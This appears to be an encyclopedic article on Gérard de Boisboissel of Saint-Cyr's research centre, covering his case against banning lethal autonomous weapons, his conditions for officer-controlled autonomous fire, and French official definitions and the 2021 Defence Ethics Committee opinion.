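# Gérard de Boisboissel and the Saint-Cyr research centre (CREC) on human command over lethal autonomous weapons

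## Military robots at Saint-Cyr and the case against a ban, 2012–2016

Gérard de Boisboissel is a research engineer at CREC, the research centre of the French army's officer academy at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, in Brittany. He writes about military robots, especially how much freedom an armed robot may have to open fire and who is responsible for the result. In 2016 he argued that an army may let a machine fire without authorisation for each shot, provided that a trained officer has switched it on, can switch it off and is responsible for using it.

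The centre dates from 1995 and took its present name in 2021, according to the French national library's (BnF) record, *Centre de recherche des Écoles de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan*. In a 2024 internship notice, *Participation au lancement d'un projet de recherche*, the French army (Armée de Terre) wrote that the centre produces studies for the military staffs, contributes to the teaching of future officers and does its own academic research. In its activity report, CREC (2022) listed four departments: ethics and law, European defence, the changing character of conflict, and defence science and technology. Boisboissel directs an observatory on new technologies for the armed forces within the department of ethics and law. He came to the field after twenty years in the telecommunications industry, and in 2013 he also became secretary general of a cyber-defence chair that Saint-Cyr shares with Sogeti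 and Thales.

CREC's first book on robots in this series, *Les robots au coeur du champ de bataille* (Doaré and Hude, 2011), collected the papers of two Paris colloquia on the ethics and law of battlefield robots. Boisboissel co-edited the next three volumes. The first, *La guerre robotisée* (Danet, Hanon and de Boisboissel, 2012), started from the premise that robots had reached the battlefield but commanders and strategists had not yet properly taken them into account. A US Army press reused chapters from it in an English volume, *Robots on the battlefield* (Doaré, Danet and colleagues, 2014). Gott (2014) announced that volume, in a notice of the same title, as a joint project with Saint-Cyr. The third, *Drones et killer robots* (Doaré, Danet and de Boisboissel, 2015), included the question of a ban in its subtitle.

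In the 2015 book, Jean-Marie Fardeau of Human Rights Watch argued for a ban, while Eric Pomès and Didier Danet argued against one. Danet, a management scholar at CREC, also wrote the introduction, which Theatrum Belli republished as *Drones et « killer robots »*. According to Danet, Boisboissel's chapter covered armies' hopes that robots would make soldiers more capable and replace them in dangerous or tedious work and in contaminated areas. Danet himself thought that a military robot is not blameworthy in itself and that rules nobody will obey are worse than useless. Both ideas reappear in Boisboissel's writing a year later.

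### Autonomy and the human in the loop

A person steers a remotely controlled robot and fires any weapon it carries. An automatic machine repeats a preprogrammed task in surroundings laid out for it, as a robot arm does on a car assembly line. Roboticists call a machine autonomous when it can also use sensors to adjust its actions to surroundings that nobody has arranged. The term doesn't imply that the machine thinks, and autonomy comes in degrees. For example, a drone may fly itself while its pilot controls every shot.

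With weapons, the function at issue is choosing and attacking a target. A much-used definition comes from a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces in its legal casebook. The report defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The word "further" means that a weapon an officer has switched on still counts as autonomous if it then picks its own targets.

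Danet argued that autonomy was too imprecise a notion to base a ban on. For him, autonomy in the full sense is the human capacity to give oneself one's own rules. The French Defence Ethics Committee later drew a similar line, reserving the term SALA for weapons able to change their own rules of operation. Boisboissel uses the English term LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) much more loosely, applying it to weapons that follow fixed rules and were in service decades ago.

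As Velez-Green (2015) explained in *The South Korean Sentry*, a machine with a human "in the loop" alerts an operator and waits for a command to fire, so it does not shoot if the operator does nothing. With a human "on the loop", the machine selects and engages targets by itself and continues unless the operator watching it shuts it down.

Armies place all this inside a chain of command, along which orders pass down and reports pass up. Commanders issue rules of engagement, which set out when, where and against whom their troops may use force. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires everyone in the chain to distinguish combatants from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain (proportionality), and to take feasible precautions before and during an attack.

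### The open letter of July 2015

On 28 July 2015, at the opening of an international conference on artificial intelligence, a group of researchers released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, hosted the letter and collected signatures. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Demis Hassabis and Stuart Russell signed it. A copy circulated by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2015) records 20,171 names, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers.

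The signatories defined autonomous weapons much as Heyns had, giving the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet pre-set criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets humans choose. They set aside the usual arguments for and against such weapons, that they spare the owner's soldiers and that they make it easier to go to war, and focused on whether to start an arms race. They reasoned that if one major power pushed ahead, others would follow, and since these weapons need no rare or costly material, factories would soon make them as cheaply as Kalashnikovs. The weapons would then reach the black market and, through it, terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. The signatories added that AI researchers, like the chemists and biologists who had backed the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, had reason not to let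 weapons discredit their field.

They wanted a ban only on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", a narrower request than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. They did not say what would make control meaningful, and they gave little argument for their claim that an arms race was "virtually inevitable". Their main concern was what happens to the world once such weapons are common, which a well-run army would not address by using them with care.

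### The reply of 2016

In May 2015, before the letter appeared, Boisboissel presented *Uses of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* at a military technology conference in Brno. The six-page paper covers the future operational benefits of such weapons, the ethical issues and several scenarios for their use on a battlefield. The following year he answered the signatories directly in *Response to the Open Letter Calling for a Ban on Autonomous Weapons*. He wrote that armies should look at what these weapons offer before condemning them over possible future misuse.

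He gave three military reasons for letting a machine fire on its own. It reacts faster than a person, so it can protect soldiers and equipment before the enemy destroys them. It can deal with a saturating attack, in which more threats arrive than the defenders can handle one at a time. It also keeps watch day and night without tiring. He based these reasons on a forecast that western armies, after years of fighting weaker opponents, would soon face phases of combat against equally strong ones.

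He gave two examples to show that such weapons already existed. One, Phalanx, is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and then assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without human help, and it first went to sea in 1980. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds. An older U.S. Navy fact file describes the gun engaging missiles and aircraft automatically, but with a human in the loop against small boats and helicopters, which are slower and easier to mistake for something harmless.

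Boisboissel's other example is the SGR-A1, a sentry robot that Samsung Techwin built for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Velez-Green describes low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software that can spot a person up to two miles away by day. The robot can call out a warning and recognise raised hands as surrender, and it carries a machine gun with a range of 800 metres. Sources disagree on whether it can fire without a human command. Boisboissel wrote only that it detects, identifies and tracks automatically, with a human on the loop. Human Rights Watch (2012) and Samsung both said that it fires if a human grants the command. Velez-Green weighed the company's denials against several reports of an autonomous mode and concluded that outsiders could not be sure.

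The Phalanx example does not rebut the letter. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who helped to publish the letter, had already addressed the same example in August 2015 in an article for The Conversation, *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. He wrote that the gun is defensive and that the signatories did not object to defensive weapons. Much of what Boisboissel defends, the protection of troops and ships from sudden attack, therefore falls outside the proposed ban.

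But he also accepted autonomous fire in attack during high-intensity combat, when a commander facing saturating threats cannot keep total control or coordinate every lethal action, and when the troops' survival and the mission's success are at stake. He imagined a future pilot who directs a squadron of unmanned combat aircraft and switches some of them to autonomous fire to protect the rest, as escort ships protect an aircraft carrier. Such an escort is hard to call defensive because it flies with the attack, and on this point he and the signatories do disagree.

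### Six conditions for autonomous fire

Boisboissel's central idea is what he calls an "autonomous shooting mode", in which the weapon fires without further approval. The machine never enters this mode on its own. He wants its programming and configuration thoroughly certified before any deployment, and he closes the article with six rules for use.

A military decision-maker with special training, probably an officer or a small group of officers, configures the weapon and turns the mode on, based on the known threat, the tactical situation and the rules of engagement. The decision-maker makes the ethical judgement at this point. Boisboissel refuses to apply the word "ethics" to anything a machine does, however sophisticated its "pseudo ethical algorithms". He draws on the Belgian philosopher Dominique Lambert, who wrote the chapter *The Irreducible and Complementary Place of Officer's Ethics*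 in the 2014 volume.

The same officers must be able to switch the mode off at any time, which requires a direct communication link with back-ups. If the machine detects a fault in its transmitter or receiver, it leaves the mode by itself. This default is sound because a weapon that nobody can reach stops shooting, but it also gives an enemy a reason to jam the link, a problem that the war in Ukraine has since made acute. Even with a working link, a person too slow to approve each shot is also too slow to veto each one. Velez-Green concedes that the operator of the Korean sentry could probably not save the first people it wrongly shot, only prevent further deaths.

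The officer activates the mode for a set area and period. Existing systems get much of their safety from limits like these and very little from sophisticated target recognition. Velez-Green reports that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the demilitarised zone as an enemy. If that is tolerable at all, it is only because fences and minefields keep civilians out. For the same reason, Boisboissel favours air, sea, undersea, desert and underground settings and considers cities unsuitable. He writes that it is very hard to pick out a target and interpret its behaviour in a dense and mixed population.

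A black box records every activation and firing decision so that investigators can later establish who ordered what. This deters carelessness and helps courts, but it doesn't help anyone during the engagement.

Boisboissel reserves the mode for saturating threats too fast for humans to react to, hostile environments, or places where human access is restricted. The first condition can be tested because reaction times can be measured. "Hostile environments" hardly restricts anything, since most battlefields qualify, and a commander who wanted to use the mode could cite it. The body of the article is stricter than this summary rule, at least for attacks.

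Boisboissel would prohibit self-learning processes, including deep learning, for detecting, acquiring and discriminating targets. He calls handing a lethal decision to a machine that has taught itself the absolute threat. Only known software that engineers have certified by formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, should be able to trigger a weapon. A learned classifier has no such specification because its behaviour comes from examples, and nobody can list in advance everything it will classify as a tank. An officer who activates it therefore does not fully know what he or she has authorised, and in Boisboissel's terms is no longer upstream of the decision. This is the most demanding of his rules and the one that technical change has made hardest to maintain. He returned to machine learning in later writings.

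### A ship under missile attack

In a hypothetical attack, a frigate's radar picks up eight missiles 24 kilometres away, all flying at 300 metres a second, so they will arrive in 80 seconds. If an officer needs 15 seconds to examine each track and approve a shot, the crew can deal with only five missiles, and the other three hit the ship. This is what Boisboissel means by saturation. Adding a second officer who checks each track as carefully would only raise the number of missiles an attacker has to send.

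Under his scheme the officer sets the gun's limits before the attack. If intelligence suggests an attack from the west within the hour, the officer sets the gun to cover only the western sector and to fire only at objects that approach the ship low and at more than 200 metres a second. The officer also excludes a corridor for friendly aircraft, checks the settings against the rules of engagement and activates the mode for thirty minutes. When the missiles come, the software compares each track with those criteria, ranks the matches by time to impact, aims, fires, checks whether the target was destroyed and moves on to the next. The officer watches and can stop the process. The recorder stores the settings, the activation time and every burst.

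The officer chooses a kind of target, a place and a period, and the machine determines which objects fit and in what order to shoot at them. This works well against missiles over open water, because almost nothing else behaves like a missile and nobody is on board. But a damaged friendly jet returning low and fast, outside its corridor, could also meet every criterion, and the gun would fire. The officer would have to account for the chosen criteria, although no human would have decided to shoot at that aircraft.

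Boisboissel and the signatories mainly disagree about whether this amounts to "meaningful human control", and neither text settles the question. He considers the officer's earlier decision to open the mode sufficient. Someone who thinks that a human must judge each target will say that control ended with that decision. Boisboissel's case is much stronger for missiles, which can arrive at 300 metres a second, than for people, who move far more slowly and may be surrendering, wounded or lost.

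### Whether there is a legal gap

Boisboissel argues that "there is no legal gap" because international humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons like any other weapon, and a commander who deploys one in violation of that law faces the ordinary sanctions before a competent court, with the black box as evidence. This was the prevailing view at CREC. In the introduction that Theatrum Belli republished, Danet dismissed the fear of a legal void as inept, arguing that the French Civil Code's articles on liability are older than the car, yet judges have applied them to road accidents without trouble.

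This correctly answers people who imagine that robots would fight outside the law, but it leaves open whether a given machine can satisfy the law that applies to it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, raised that question at a UN meeting in Geneva in April 2016. In her briefing paper, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), she treated the ability to understand a situation well enough to tell combatants from others as a condition for any lawful autonomy. Boisboissel partly agrees, since he would keep these weapons out of cities.

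His account of responsibility also works best in the easy case, where a commander breaks the law by deploying the weapon and is plainly liable. The frigate commander who followed every rule and shot down a friendly jet may have committed no offence, and the question of liability then passes to the manufacturer, the certifying authority or the state. Danet admitted that dividing liability for harm to third parties could be complicated, but thought it no more complicated than in medical or industrial accidents. That may be true of compensation, but it is less convincing for criminal guilt, which normally requires a person who meant the harm or was at fault in causing it.

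### Would a ban be futile?

Boisboissel's last argument against the letter is that a ban could not work. AI will spread through shops, homes and security services, he reasons, armies increasingly build on civilian technology, and anyone can adapt freely available recognition software to a weapon. He calls prohibition "complicated and delusional". Other French writers had also argued against a ban, but for a different reason. *Terminator Ethics*, a 2014 article in the journal *Politique étrangère*, recommended regulation over prohibition, arguing that the moral and legal problems these weapons raise are not very different from those of weapons already in use.

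The signatories also say that the weapons will be cheap and easy to make, but they conclude that states should stop before mass production begins. Although availability alone does not settle which conclusion is right, it does show that a ban would be hard to police. The Korean sentry robot, the SGR-A1, is good evidence of this. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, several news outlets and a university report for the US Office of Naval Research all described it as having an autonomous mode. Samsung denied this, and Velez-Green, who considered both accounts, could not be sure which was right. Whether the robot has such a mode may depend on a setting in its software. Inspectors would find it harder to count machines whose operators could remove the human approval step in an afternoon than to count missiles.

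A rule that is hard to police may still change what states do. Walsh wrote in The Conversation that some states have broken or never joined the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, but that stigma has still limited the use of these weapons. He added that China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before the UN prohibited them, and that no army was using them. The comparison is imperfect because a blinding laser is a distinct object, while autonomy can be just one mode of a weapon. But the SGR-A1 affair, which did involve a robotic weapon, offers some support. Velez-Green, who argued against a ban, thought that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an autonomous mode even if it existed, given the bad press. Contributors to a United Nations disarmament paper saw no technical barrier to such weapons but "arguably normative barriers"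 to using them against people or near civilians.

Boisboissel also warned that condemning autonomous weapons would hold back defences against them, such as interception, cyber protection and techniques for regaining control of a machine. A total ban on research might have that effect, but the ban the signatories proposed would not have covered defensive systems.

The futility argument is also hard to reconcile with his sixth rule, an absolute prohibition on self-learning software in targeting. Such software is as easy to obtain as anything else on his list of civilian technologies, and a state or an armed group could ignore the prohibition as readily as a ban on autonomous weapons. He evidently still thinks it worth having as a standard for armies that intend to obey the law, and the signatories could defend their ban on the same grounds.

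## Why a robot must answer to a commander: writings of 2018 to 2022

In 2016 Boisboissel argued that an officer must switch on autonomous fire and take responsibility for it. He said less about why a machine that reacts faster than any soldier should obey a human commander. Between 2018 and 2022 he explained this more fully, relying less on the law than on what commanders do in battle and what machines cannot do for them.

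In *La nécessaire place du chef militaire dans les systèmes d'armes robotisés autonomes*, a chapter on the commander's place in autonomous robotic weapons, de Boisboissel and Guillaume Venard set out why a robot must answer to a commander. The chapter appeared in CREC's *Autonomie et létalité en robotique militaire* (2018), a 264-page special issue of a French defence journal. The issue grew out of two conferences, one in December 2016 on what people mean by autonomy in military robotics, and one in February 2018 on building legal and ethical norms into robotic weapons at the design stage.

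### The argument for subordination

A commander decides the purpose of a military action, adapts the plan as events unfold and answers for the outcome. Boisboissel calls this giving meaning to the action. Since no commander can do everything in person, armies work by subsidiarity, in which the commander gives a subordinate a mission and lets the subordinate choose the means. A captain may tell a lieutenant to hold a bridge until dusk without saying where to park each vehicle. This works only if the captain trusts the lieutenant to understand the purpose of the order and to stop when a new one arrives.

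In *Conscience artificielle et monde militaire* (2019), Boisboissel wrote, citing the chapter with Venard, that a robot able to set its own rules and objectives, disobey, or leave the limits set for it is of no interest to a military leader. If such a robot took the lieutenant's place, the captain would lose control of part of the unit and still have to answer for it. He later wrote that a robot must sit inside the chain of command, take orders and counter-orders, and report. He also repeated the 2016 requirement that its leader be able to take it out of autonomous mode at any time.

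The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia reached a similar conclusion in the same volume, in *La révolution de l'Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie* (2018). Like Danet, he separated autonomy in the strict sense, setting one's own rules, from the looser sense that engineers use. A loosely autonomous car asked to drive to the swimming pool works out the route, while a strictly autonomous one might refuse to go because the parking there is poor. A loosely autonomous weapon might attack anything with a given radar signature, whereas a strictly autonomous one would choose its targets by its own criteria. Ganascia thought that no remotely responsible soldier would want a strictly autonomous weapon, and that nobody knew how to build one.

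He used this distinction to dismiss the open letters against autonomous weapons, which he took to be about machines that set their own goals. But the signatories' example, a quadcopter that finds and attacks targets using pre-set criteria, is autonomous only in the loose sense, so the distinction doesn't answer their concern.

Boisboissel's argument has a similar gap. Armies have good reason to want obedient weapons, since a disobedient one would be useless, but this doesn't show that engineers can make them. An army may order a machine that is meant to stay within its limits, believe after testing that it does, and discover otherwise in combat. Boisboissel's assertion that no army anywhere will use equipment it does not control is not quite true either. An army under enough pressure may accept a weapon that it cannot call back. Ganascia mentions the landmine as a weapon that already selects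 its target and fires without human intervention. A mine cannot be given counter-orders, sends no reports and may stay armed long after the war, yet armies have laid mines by the million because they were cheap and they worked.

The appeal to subsidiarity is also weaker than it looks. A captain trusts a lieutenant partly because they have trained together and the lieutenant can grasp what the captain would want in an unforeseen case. Boisboissel denies that a machine can have this kind of relationship with anyone, so when he writes that leaders must trust their robots, he can only mean that leaders must find the robots reliable. Reliability justifies giving a machine a task under known conditions, but not leaving it to handle unforeseen cases, which is much of what subsidiarity is for.

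### Will and moral judgement

In the 2019 article, published in a journal devoted to the thought of the Jesuit philosopher Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Boisboissel asks whether an artificial consciousness could make military robots behave well. He takes two senses of consciousness from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene: being awake, and being aware of a particular piece of information. A machine has a rough equivalent of the first when its sensors are powered and its processor is running. It can also classify, store and correlate information, but Boisboissel doesn't accept that it is aware of doing so, as the second sense requires. He adds a third sense, the ability to judge one's own choices. For an armed robot, that would mean weighing the moral consequences of an action and checking it against the rules of engagement and international humanitarian law.

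He thinks a machine cannot have this third ability because moral judgement requires interpretation. If engineers could turn that interpretation into equations, the result would be fixed rules of law, and morality is not a set of fixed rules. In his view, a machine also has no will. It runs algorithms in response to its sensors and, at most, contains a human will in algorithmic form.

If machines have no will, a robot cannot disobey as a mutinous soldier does, and the warning against disobedient machines seems to describe something that cannot happen. A commander still has to fear that a robot will do something nobody ordered because its software has misread the scene or its designers failed to anticipate a situation.

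Boisboissel draws philosophical support from Dominique Lambert, whom he had already followed in 2016. In a passage Boisboissel quotes from the 2018 volume, Lambert grants that engineers can program a system to check whether it satisfies certain rules. Ethical evaluation also requires understanding what the act is, attending to its context and grasping the intention behind it. Some situations are so complex or so new that a person has to step outside the existing rules to preserve their spirit, and there are no rules for when to do so. If someone wrote one, a situation could still arise in which following it defeated its purpose.

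In Boisboissel's examples, a smiling man may mean harm, while a man with a closed, angry face may be angry only with himself. An enemy soldier may be ready to fire but waiting for an order. A child may aim a toy gun at a patrol. A rule that permits fire at anyone pointing a weapon would lead to the child's death, and an exception for children would fail when a child carries a real rifle. Saint-Cyr trains its officers to exercise discernment because no two such cases are exactly alike.

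This is a good argument against a machine that follows written rules, but a weaker one against a machine that learns from examples, which might learn to tell most toy guns from real ones without anyone stating how. Boisboissel replies that every situation is unique, but the lieutenant also faces unique situations and also learned from earlier cases. Boisboissel's argument about responsibility is stronger. Even a machine that classified every case correctly could not be punished or explain itself to a court as the person who chose to shoot.

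He also concedes that if programmers could turn international humanitarian law into algorithms, a machine might follow it better than a person, because stress, anger, fear and the desire for revenge would not affect the machine. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had gone further. He obtained US Army funding in 2006 to work on an artificial conscience, and later estimated that, with enough money, "ethical" robots were 10 or 20 years away. Boisboissel is more cautious. In 2019 he expected machines to perceive their surroundings and the dangers in them within about five years, to help commanders decide within ten, and to respect the law in every context only later. On that timetable, armies would have capable robots well before those robots could always follow the law, and the commander would have to supply the legal judgment they lacked.

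### The lieutenant at the crossroads

The article's longest example is the testimony of Captain Clément H., a cavalry officer who in 2011 was a lieutenant leading a platoon of armoured vehicles. His unit was raiding a large city in a French-speaking African country. After more than an hour of fighting the area went quiet, and his captain ordered the platoon to resume its advance. The lieutenant felt that a threat was still near and sent a sergeant to probe a crossroads some fifty metres ahead. The sergeant reported that it was clear, but the lieutenant sent him back, while the captain pressed for speed and could not understand the delay. Then the sergeant's vehicle reversed quickly, and he reported a BMP-2, a Soviet-designed infantry fighting vehicle, waiting on the left of the crossroads. The platoon destroyed it a few minutes later. Looking back, the officer said that objectively they could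 have advanced, but that he had not felt right about it.

Boisboissel concludes that such an intuition often escapes rational analysis and that engineers are very unlikely to be able to code it. One story is not enough to support that conclusion. Officers remember the hunches that saved their lives and tend to forget those that wasted twenty minutes, and nobody knows how many there were of each. The lieutenant may also have noticed something, such as an empty street or a change in noise, without being able to name it. Machine learning is fairly good at picking up faint patterns that people cannot put into words.

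The story is better evidence on whether total obedience is desirable, a question Boisboissel doesn't raise. The lieutenant had an order to advance and a report that the way was clear, but he stalled. A robot built for the total obedience that Boisboissel demands in the same article would have driven into the crossroads. The lieutenant was valuable partly because he interpreted his captain's order in light of its purpose and delayed carrying it out.

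According to Boisboissel, the French soldier's code requires obedience within the law and the customs of war, so a soldier must refuse a criminal order. Each human subordinate is therefore a possible check on a bad commander. Perfectly obedient machines remove that check, so a commander with a hundred of them could have a criminal order carried out without anyone else's consent.

### Designers, leaders and operators

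For Boisboissel, human command depends partly on how engineers build the machine. Writing in English, he later divided responsibility for autonomous systems into three levels. Designers should apply a precautionary principle to their algorithms, allow for an operator in the loop, and restrict the machine to its intended purpose and environment. He keeps the limits in space and time and the remote off-switch from 2016, and adds that the machine should be able to shut itself down when its software detects an unexpected and potentially dangerous situation.

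Leaders decide whether and when to use the system. They should train people and machines together as a unit, include the machines in their tactical planning throughout a mission, and define the rules of engagement under which a machine may become active. Operators, who are closest to events, should ask before activation whether the system is appropriate and, if it carries weapons, whether an armed response would be proportionate. Boisboissel gives operators this task because a machine can calculate probabilities, but probabilities leave out much of what matters in a complicated situation on the ground.

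The software itself should contain what he calls red lines, which are limits on the machine's behaviour. They cover technical constraints, legal or ethical rules, and unwanted or unpredictable actions. Embedded safeguards are meant to ensure that the machine never crosses them.

How well this works depends on the limit. A robot can compare its position with a boundary on a map and lock its gun when it is outside, so engineers can test such a safeguard thoroughly. A ban on firing at civilians is much harder to enforce, because the safeguard works only if the software has already recognised the person as a civilian. If the classifier mistakes a farmer with a shovel for a rifleman, the robot breaks the rule without detecting the error.

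Red lines are also hard to reconcile with Boisboissel's insistence that the leader's choices must prevail over those of an AI at all times. If a commander orders a robot to fire into a protected zone, either the safeguard blocks the shot and the commander's choice doesn't prevail, or the commander can override the safeguard and it is no longer a red line. The best reading seems to be that the block carries out an earlier order from a higher authority, the state that approved the design. This would restore some of the check that obedience removes. But the robot would then answer to the state as well as to the officer in the field, and Boisboissel doesn't say which takes precedence.

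Certification is the other safeguard. Evaluators often have to test an autonomous system as a black box, controlling what the sensors receive and observing what the machine does without seeing the processing in between. Boisboissel prefers "white box" algorithms, whose workings evaluators can inspect, and wants them to check whether anyone could divert the machine from its purpose, deliberately or by accident. He admits that the complexity of the algorithms makes traditional simulation testing difficult.

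### From a ban on learning to supervision of it

In the later English text, Boisboissel writes that military leaders will be responsible for the proper learning and use of self-learning machines. They must supervise the learning before a machine enters regular service and keep control of it afterwards. Where formal methods are too difficult, designers should confine the machine to known situations in which they can model the decision. The text doesn't repeat the 2016 ban on self-learning software in targeting.

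He uses "supervision" to mean oversight by people in authority. Engineers use "supervised learning" more narrowly, to mean training a system on examples that people have labelled. Such a system can still learn the wrong thing. If every tank in the training pictures stands in a forest, the software may learn to recognise forests rather than tanks.

He also asks that learning systems explain their decisions in terms an operator can follow. He compares them to a robot lawn mower, whose owner knows that it will mow the lawn but not which path it will take. The path hardly matters for mowing, but with a weapon it may determine who is hit, so Boisboissel wants an interface that shows the steps of the machine's reasoning. This would help in training, certification and any later inquiry. It would help much less in the engagements for which he most wants autonomous fire, because they leave an officer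 no time to approve a shot or read the reasons for it.

Boisboissel never writes that a self-learning system may now choose human targets, and his silence does not imply that it may. But the newer approach changes what has to be checked. The earlier rule excluded a whole class of software, and an inspector could in principle have enforced it by asking how the programmers had made the code. Now someone has to judge whether the leaders supervised enough and whether the explanation was good enough, and Boisboissel sets no threshold for either.

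His position on lethal weapons themselves changed less. He still considers LAWS, in his own broad sense of the term, justifiable in much the same limited cases, such as saturation attacks and areas closed to people. He now prefers to call them semi-autonomous because he wants operators to control them, and the "autonomous shooting mode" of 2016 has become a "semi-autonomous fire" mode. The new name emphasizes the officer who delegates, but once the officer has done so, the weapon presumably still fires without further approval.

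### Infantry under fire

Boisboissel's *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé* (2022) tests these ideas against the experience of foot soldiers. It draws on *Sous le feu*, French officer Michel Goya's study of behaviour under fire, which cadets at Saint-Cyr have to read. The robot remains a tool of the commander and a partner for the troops, "docile" and safe as long as the technology is reliable. For precision fire, he describes a soldier identifying the target and authorising the shot, which a robot then fires so that the soldier doesn't have to expose himself to aim. The commander takes full responsibility for the decision to fire.

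Following Goya, Boisboissel writes that a soldier in intense combat can attend to about seven things. The soldier's weapon, orders, comrades and surroundings use up this capacity, so he concludes that a soldier in contact with the enemy becomes completely unable to pilot a robot and may forget it is there. He therefore proposes placing a robotic support team slightly to the rear, near the commander, and letting the soldiers in front take over a machine on request. The team's operators would face a tunnel effect, in which they stare at their screens and lose sight of the tactical situation.

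Robots then need some autonomy for reasons unrelated to missiles. If a robot is following a soldier who suddenly dives into a ditch, it should stop and reverse by itself to an earlier position, because everyone is too busy to tell it to. This autonomy is harmless in a robot that carries rucksacks, but if the robot is armed, the people nearest the danger, who know most about who is in front of them, are often the least able to give it a counter-order.

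Command can also weaken without any fault in the software. Boisboissel observes that in demonstrations with ground robots, the infantry often move at the machine's pace, turning round to see whether it has crossed a ditch or got through a wood and waiting for it before each new phase. In a disorderly retreat, soldiers may leave their protection to the robots. The machines' limits would then shape what the unit did, even though the soldiers were still formally in command.

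### Where Lambert draws the line

Lambert (2022), in *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité*, describes another way to lose control, which does not require any single machine to break a rule. When many autonomous systems on both sides of a battle interact at high speed, they can produce collective behaviour that nobody designed. One side's drones react to the other's, each reaction triggers a stronger one, and a small disturbance that would normally die out grows. Software that learns without supervision during the fighting increases the danger. The weapons may then stop serving the purposes that military and political authorities set for them, although they have no will of their own. Boisboissel's account of the disobedient machine leaves out this risk, and he recommends swarms in his infantry paper of the same year, noting that they need individual and collective autonomy.

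Lambert shares much of his framework. He holds that a weapon with some freedom of action must still carry out the intentions of those who deployed it, and that its link to authority gives its actions meaning and makes responsibility traceable. On these terms, he accepts purely defensive robotic systems that protect people and installations. But he treats the link as a precondition for developing a weapon, and he considers it illegitimate to use weapons that risk escaping the control of the authorities who deploy them.

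Lambert and Boisboissel agree that a machine cannot make an ethical judgement. Lambert infers that some machines should never exist, so he wants international legal instruments that block such weapons in advance. These would build on Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful. He also suggests studying a worldwide detection system modelled on the one that monitors the nuclear test ban. Boisboissel mostly infers that an officer must be in charge of the machines. He called prohibition delusional in 2016, though he later mentioned a binding international framework as one possible way to restrict unlawful uses.

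## The Defence Ethics Committee's 2021 opinion compared with Boisboissel's rules

While Boisboissel was refining his case, the French state was deciding which weapons to refuse and what to call them. A broad definition would have included missile defences that French warships had carried for decades, while a narrow one might not have applied to any weapon that an army owned or wanted.

### French definitions, 2018–2020

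In July 2018 the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE) produced an exploratory concept on artificial intelligence and automated systems. The retired general Arnaud Sainte-Claire Deville summarised its three grades in *Dissuader demain de l'emploi d'armes nouvelles*. A supervised system automates basic tasks such as navigation and aiming. A semi-autonomous system carries out its tasks without human help beyond the initial programming. An autonomous system has no link of subordination to the chain of command, so nobody can control it or switch it off.

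The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) reproduces the fuller definitions in an appendix. Under these definitions, only a human may change a semi-autonomous system's programming, rules or mission, and each mission has strict limits in space and time. The appendix also includes a warning that the International Committee of the Red Cross counts some of these systems as autonomous, a difference that affects weapons already in service.

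France used the narrow sense of the word at the UN talks on conventional weapons in Geneva in August 2019. Its delegates defined LAWS as systems that can set or alter the framework of their own mission without human validation and use lethal force without any human control or oversight. Four months earlier, Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, had promised that "Terminator" would not parade on Bastille Day. The committee later remarked that the French definitions describe an extreme case. It added that some experts consider a machine able to modify its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a human would have had to program that ability.

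Two members of the National Assembly, de Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020), in *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, adopted a wider definition from Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, then director of the strategic research institute IRSEM. It defines SALA as weapons that choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. Apart from the phrase "in a changing environment", this is close to the definition Heyns gave the UN in 2013. Because of that phrase, the deputies could class both Phalanx and the Korean sentry robot as merely automatic, since each gives a preprogrammed response to a known threat.

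They also reprinted a scale by Thierry Berthier, an associate researcher at CREC. It runs from L0, a fully remote-controlled weapon, to L5, a weapon that people can stop only by destroying it. At L4 the machine selects a target and opens fire, but a supervisor can switch it off. Boisboissel proposed a simpler division between semi-autonomous lethal weapons, which he called SALSA, and SALA. The deputies placed his SALSA at levels L2 to L4 and agreed that only L5 weapons should be called SALA. This is hard to reconcile with the definition they had just adopted, because an L4 weapon on a crowded battlefield also chooses and engages targets alone.

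Boisboissel's "autonomous shooting mode" of 2016 belongs at L4. The weapon he then called a LAWS was a SALSA in the French vocabulary he later used. De Ganay and Gouttefarde printed his diagram of how a commander decides to switch an armed robot to semi-automatic fire, but also wrote that no commander could ever leave the firing decision to an autonomous system. The two positions are compatible only if the "firing decision" means the earlier choice to switch the mode on.

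### What the committee refuses and what it accepts

Parly asked the committee for its opinion in January 2020 and received it on 29 April 2021. The committee's eighteen members, civilian and military, included two former chiefs of staff, a neurologist, a historian and a bank president. Bernard Pêcheur, a senior member of the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court), chaired it. The committee wrote definitions and rules that officials could apply to any weapon, rather than judging weapons one by one.

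The committee defines a SALA as a lethal weapon whose programming lets it change its own operating rules, especially those on engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. It can also compute a decision to act when no human commander has assessed the situation. The official English text calls these weapons LAWS.

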